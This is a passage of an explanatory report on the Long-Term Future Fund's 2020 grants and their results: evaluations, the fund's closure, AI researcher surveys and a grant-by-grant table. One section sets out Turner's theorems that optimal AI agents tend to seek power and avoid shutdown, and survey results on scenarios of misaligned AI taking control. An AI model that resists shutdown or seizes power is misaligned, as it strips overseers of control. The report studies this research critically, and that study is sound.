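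Miles's first grant was one of two examples Sempere published. Miles had made nine videos in the two years since, averaging 107,000 views. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and thought that even 30 cents, which allowed for Miles's other income, would be cheap. He rated the grant more successful than expected, but said the videos' value probably depended on whether they produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society. He considered this uncertain, and the forum dispute had not settled it either.

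Sempere also found that people did significantly better when they had already done the kind of work they were applying to do. This is mildly encouraging for the September round, in which Miles, Turner and Collman were returning grantees. It is weak evidence, though, because the sample was small and experienced people's work may be easier to find.

He kept the other assessments private, except for one of a community centre in Moscow, because a negative review might hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and some of his judgments might be wrong. Managers who saw the private version said it was at least somewhat useful, but donors could not use it to check particular grants.

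### Later evaluations and the end of the fund

The managers also wanted more evaluation. One said in the December 2020 session that many grants were too small to justify a detailed review, so the fund should choose cases to review where managers had disagreed, donors had objected, or there was a possible conflict of interest. The grants to Miles, CHAI, AI Impacts and the Center for Election Science would all have qualified.

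In 2024 a forum user criticised a $100,000 grant from 2022 for a video game about AI safety that had still not appeared. One of the fund's managers replied that there should be more public evaluation of past grants, and that the fund had paid for some reviews but had been unhappy with the results. The manager listed Miles's videos among the work that would be valuable to review, but did not say in the reply what was wrong with the commissioned reviews or which grants they covered, so those reviews provide no evidence about this round.

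The most favourable outside judgment came from Giving What We Can, an organisation that recommends charities and funds to donors. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), it gave the LTFF its top rating and assigned it half the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks. It found that the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money, but that the managers needed to record their reasons better and answer applicants faster. Bergal had made a similar point about speed in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, though she saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined.

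Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and correspondence. It found no clear reason to prefer either the LTFF or a fund run by Longview Philanthropy. Michael Townsend (2023) explained in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* that such comparisons are hard because experts on catastrophic risks often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and they have no widely accepted measures of success.

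By then the LTFF was also much larger. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. It approved 37% of applications in that period, compared with about one in six in 2020. A good rating for the fund in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the twelve grants it announced in September 2020 were good.

EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) gave several reasons for ending the fund. Other grantmakers had set up large programmes for the kind of small grants that few had made in 2017. The managers had other work that they thought would do more good, and some of the grants they liked best carried legal and reputational risks for CEA. They planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had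 started, and to give about $0.9 million to the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the more important conflict was that many recipients would probably be the managers' friends and former colleagues. Donors had raised much the same worry in 2020.

*Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can's page on the successor fund, says the 2023 rating does not carry over, because the new fund has different managers and a narrower purpose. Giving What We Can expects to evaluate that fund in early 2027. The same caution applies to using the 2023 rating for earlier years. Of the five managers who chose the September 2020 grants, only Bergal and Habryka were among the six people who wrote the report on 2022 and early 2023.

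## What the grantees had done by 2026

The grants to Alex Turner, Alexis Carlier and AI Impacts left the clearest record, because all three led to published research. It is harder to tell how much of that research would have existed without the fund. Dates can show whether a project began before its grant, and acknowledgements can identify its funders, but neither can show whether somebody else would have paid for it.

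### Turner's theorems on power

Turner received a grant in January 2020 to study when and why AI designs seek power, and he did so. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many simple environments, most goals are best served by keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Some researchers had long expected any highly intelligent agent to behave this way, while others thought the worry came from imagining machines as people.

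The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, which is the training of AI systems by reward. In this model, the world has a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

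Turner and his co-authors defined power as the ability to achieve many different goals. To measure the power of a state, they took a range of reward functions, worked out how much an optimal agent starting there could collect under each, and averaged the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which they subtract because the agent has no control over it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

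Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states is better has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

The main results are about which actions are optimal. In a simple example, an agent can go left to shutdown or right to two other states, in either of which it can stay. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so going right is optimal in the other four. If there were 99 alternatives to shutdown and all the rewards were different, shutdown would be optimal in only 1% of the orders.

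The general proof pairs up reward functions. If one set of options contains a copy of another, each reward function that favours the smaller set can be matched with a different one that favours the larger set, made by swapping some of the rewards. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger set as the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to stay alive than to die at once, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

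"Most" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards, each counted equally. This seriously limits what the theorems can predict, because designers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this, but thought it might still be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also cautioned that trained systems are rarely optimal, that agents in real tasks often see only part of their situation, and that they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also did not know when an agent that gains power takes it from others.

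Even within the model, the position with more power is not always the better choice. In one of the paper's examples, one path leads to three final states, and a quicker path leads to only two of them. The first path gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal two thirds of the time because the first is usually a detour.

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. Its argument relies instead on retargetability, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can direct the same decision process towards different outcomes. An agent with power can bring about far more outcomes than one without it, so most settings will direct it towards outcomes that require power. For trained systems, the prediction holds only to the extent that they optimise their training reward.

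Turner later doubted that they do. He argued that in modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each behaviour is reinforced, which gives little reason to think the finished system will pursue reward as a goal. He described his theorems as irrelevant counting arguments, which infer that a feature is likely because most possibilities have it, and said he had misdirected thousands of hours to them. He also regretted ignoring an early critic who told him that thinking about optimal policies was misguided. He did not retract the mathematics. He remained proud of the first paper within its scope and thought the later work had a better chance of applying to real systems.

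The theorems also drew attention from philosophers. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raised five challenges to results of this kind, including Turner's. It disputed their use as evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity, so its challenges could be right even if the proofs contain no errors.

The fund deserves some credit for this work. The acknowledgements list the LTFF and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks, as Turner's funders. CHAI also supported him and his co-authors Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch. The first version of the paper appeared in December 2019, a month before this grant, so the grant cannot have started the project. But the grant probably helped Turner extend and improve the paper, which he and his colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2021. The fund had already given him $30,000 in 2019 and later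 gave him another $30,000, so it makes more sense to credit its support for his whole doctorate than this one payment.

### The survey of AI risk researchers

Carlier ran his survey with Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett in August 2020. They sent it to 135 researchers, mostly at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They reported the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

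They asked respondents to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, one that kills off humanity or leaves it permanently and drastically short of its potential. They did not ask how likely this was. Respondents divided the probability among five scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for the sixth.

Few individual researchers thought the scenarios were about equally likely, even though those medians could give that impression. Each scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

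Three of the five scenarios involved misaligned AI systems taking control of the future, and the median respondent gave these a combined 50%. One of the three was the "Superintelligence" scenario, named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book. About 69% of respondents said they now thought it less likely than when they entered the field. They may have come to expect one of the other catastrophes to happen first, rather than rejecting Bostrom's reasoning.

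Asya Bergal had hoped the survey would record views that researchers had never written down. It partly did, because some respondents described other scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. But the grant's main purpose had been to learn which arguments had persuaded researchers, and the published results cover those arguments less than they cover which scenarios researchers found likely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published a shortened version of the results and offered the full version on request. The survey also reached readers outside the field through *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's widely read blog Astral Codex Ten.

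The questions' definition of an AI catastrophe seemed to include disasters caused by having too little AI, such as a nuclear war that a well-designed system would have prevented. The three researchers accepted that they should have made this clearer. They also said that the scenarios partly overlapped and that they would do many things differently next time, but they thought their main findings held up. The finding that researchers disagreed does seem to hold up, though some of the disagreement may have come from people reading the questions differently.

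The result matches the purpose of the $5,000 fairly well, but the fund's influence on it is uncertain. The survey was circulating before the fund announced the grant in September. The three researchers wrote in their acknowledgements that the project grew out of AI Safety Camp, where newcomers try out research in teams, and a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They did not mention the LTFF. The grant may have paid for Carlier's time, but the survey would probably have happened in some form without it.

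### AI Impacts and its surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts went on to run much larger surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported answers from 738 AI researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. As far as they knew, the 2023 survey was the largest of its kind at the time.

The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The gap of about 70 years is hard to explain because the two questions are so similar. The wording of the question about tasks also affected the answers. When asked to name a year for a given probability, respondents expected machines to master every task in 17 years, but when asked to give a probability for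 a given year, they expected it to take 34. The forecasts are therefore better evidence of how AI researchers' views were changing in 2023 than of when machines will reach these milestones.

The answers about risk attracted the most criticism. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who regretted taking part. He said the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern.

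AI Impacts' *FAQ* defended the survey's methods in October 2025, comparing its 15% response rate with 4% for a somewhat larger survey by another team. A 15% response rate still allows considerable bias, but Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so people already committed to the subject did not dominate the sample. This evidence addresses the complaint about who took part better than it addresses van Erven's objection to the questions.

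In late November 2026, AI Impacts listed Grace as its only researcher, along with two support staff and 18 past contributors. Bergal was among the past contributors, as were three people who had given AI Impacts as their affiliation in the 2025 paper. In July 2025 Grace had replied to a forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon. At the start of 2026, the latest post on the AI Impacts blog was still the October defence of the 2023 survey's methods.

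The LTFF can take little direct credit for the surveys. Grace and colleagues listed Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, and the first of the two surveys took place nearly two years after the grant. Grace, Bergal and two colleagues published a study of sudden jumps in technological progress sooner after the grant, in March 2021. But Adam Gleave had already praised that work when he explained the grant, so the money could only have helped them continue it. The $75,000 mainly helped keep the organisation going, and its value depends on whether another donor would otherwise have provided the money.

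### Grants with less to go on

The Center for Election Science could spend its $50,000 as it chose, so nobody can match the money to a particular campaign. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $44,000 for the organisation's general work in the second half of 2020. The LTFF provided 53% of the two grants combined and a smaller share of the organisation's whole income. Any credit for a successful campaign has to be divided among these donors and the local people who ran it.

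Credit for Robert Miles's videos is also hard to divide because some of them could count as results of either his first grant or his second. Nuño Sempere's favourable rating of the first grant was based on two years of videos, including about nine months after the second. The rating therefore gives the second grant some support, but adding up separate view counts for the two grants would count some views twice.

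Grants for events are easier to judge. The fund's money went directly to Claudia Shi and Victor Veitch's gathering at NeurIPS, so its effect is as easy to trace as any in the round. The pandemic postponed the other two events, Gopal Sarma's workshop and the CaSPAR camp.

Joe Collman's and Charlie Rogers-Smith's grants were partly meant to help them find their next positions. A later job would fit that aim, but it would be at least as much evidence of their ability as of the grant's effect. This applies especially to Rogers-Smith, whose grant was only short-term bridge funding.

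CHAI's engineer was supposed to help students with their projects, so the results would mostly appear under other people's names. CHAI supported Turner's paper, but that isn't evidence of the engineer's work, because the paper is mainly mathematical proof. Evidence of what Gavin Taylor's antiviral study achieved would have to come from his own calculations, not from general progress on the technique, because other groups had already begun similar work.

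In the table, "not traced" leaves open whether a grant succeeded and is not a sign that it failed.

| Recipient | Purpose | Documented result | Link to the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Research on when AI designs seek power | Theorems published at NeurIPS in 2021, and a more general version in 2022 | Moderate: the fund is acknowledged, but the project came first and had other funders |
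| Alexis Carlier | Survey of experts on AI risk | 75 responses and a published summary | Moderate: close match, but the project began elsewhere |
| AI Impacts | Research on the future of AI | Study of technological jumps in 2021; large surveys in 2022 and 2023 | Weak for the surveys, possible for the 2021 study |
| Robert Miles | AI safety videos and media support | Nine videos from 2019 to 2021, some before this grant | Moderate: overlaps with his first grant |
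| Claudia Shi | Social event at NeurIPS | Event for about 100 people | Strong |
| CaSPAR | Summer camp | Moved from 2020 to 2021; later result not traced | Unknown |
| Gopal Sarma | Workshop on verified software | Postponed; later result not traced | Unknown |
| Center for Election Science | Better voting methods | Not traced | Shared with other donors |
| CHAI | Research engineer | Not traced | Unknown |
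| Joe Collman | Research on AI safety via debate | Not traced | Unknown |
| Charlie Rogers-Smith | Research and job applications | Not traced | Unknown |
| Gavin Taylor | Antiviral study | Not traced | Unknown |
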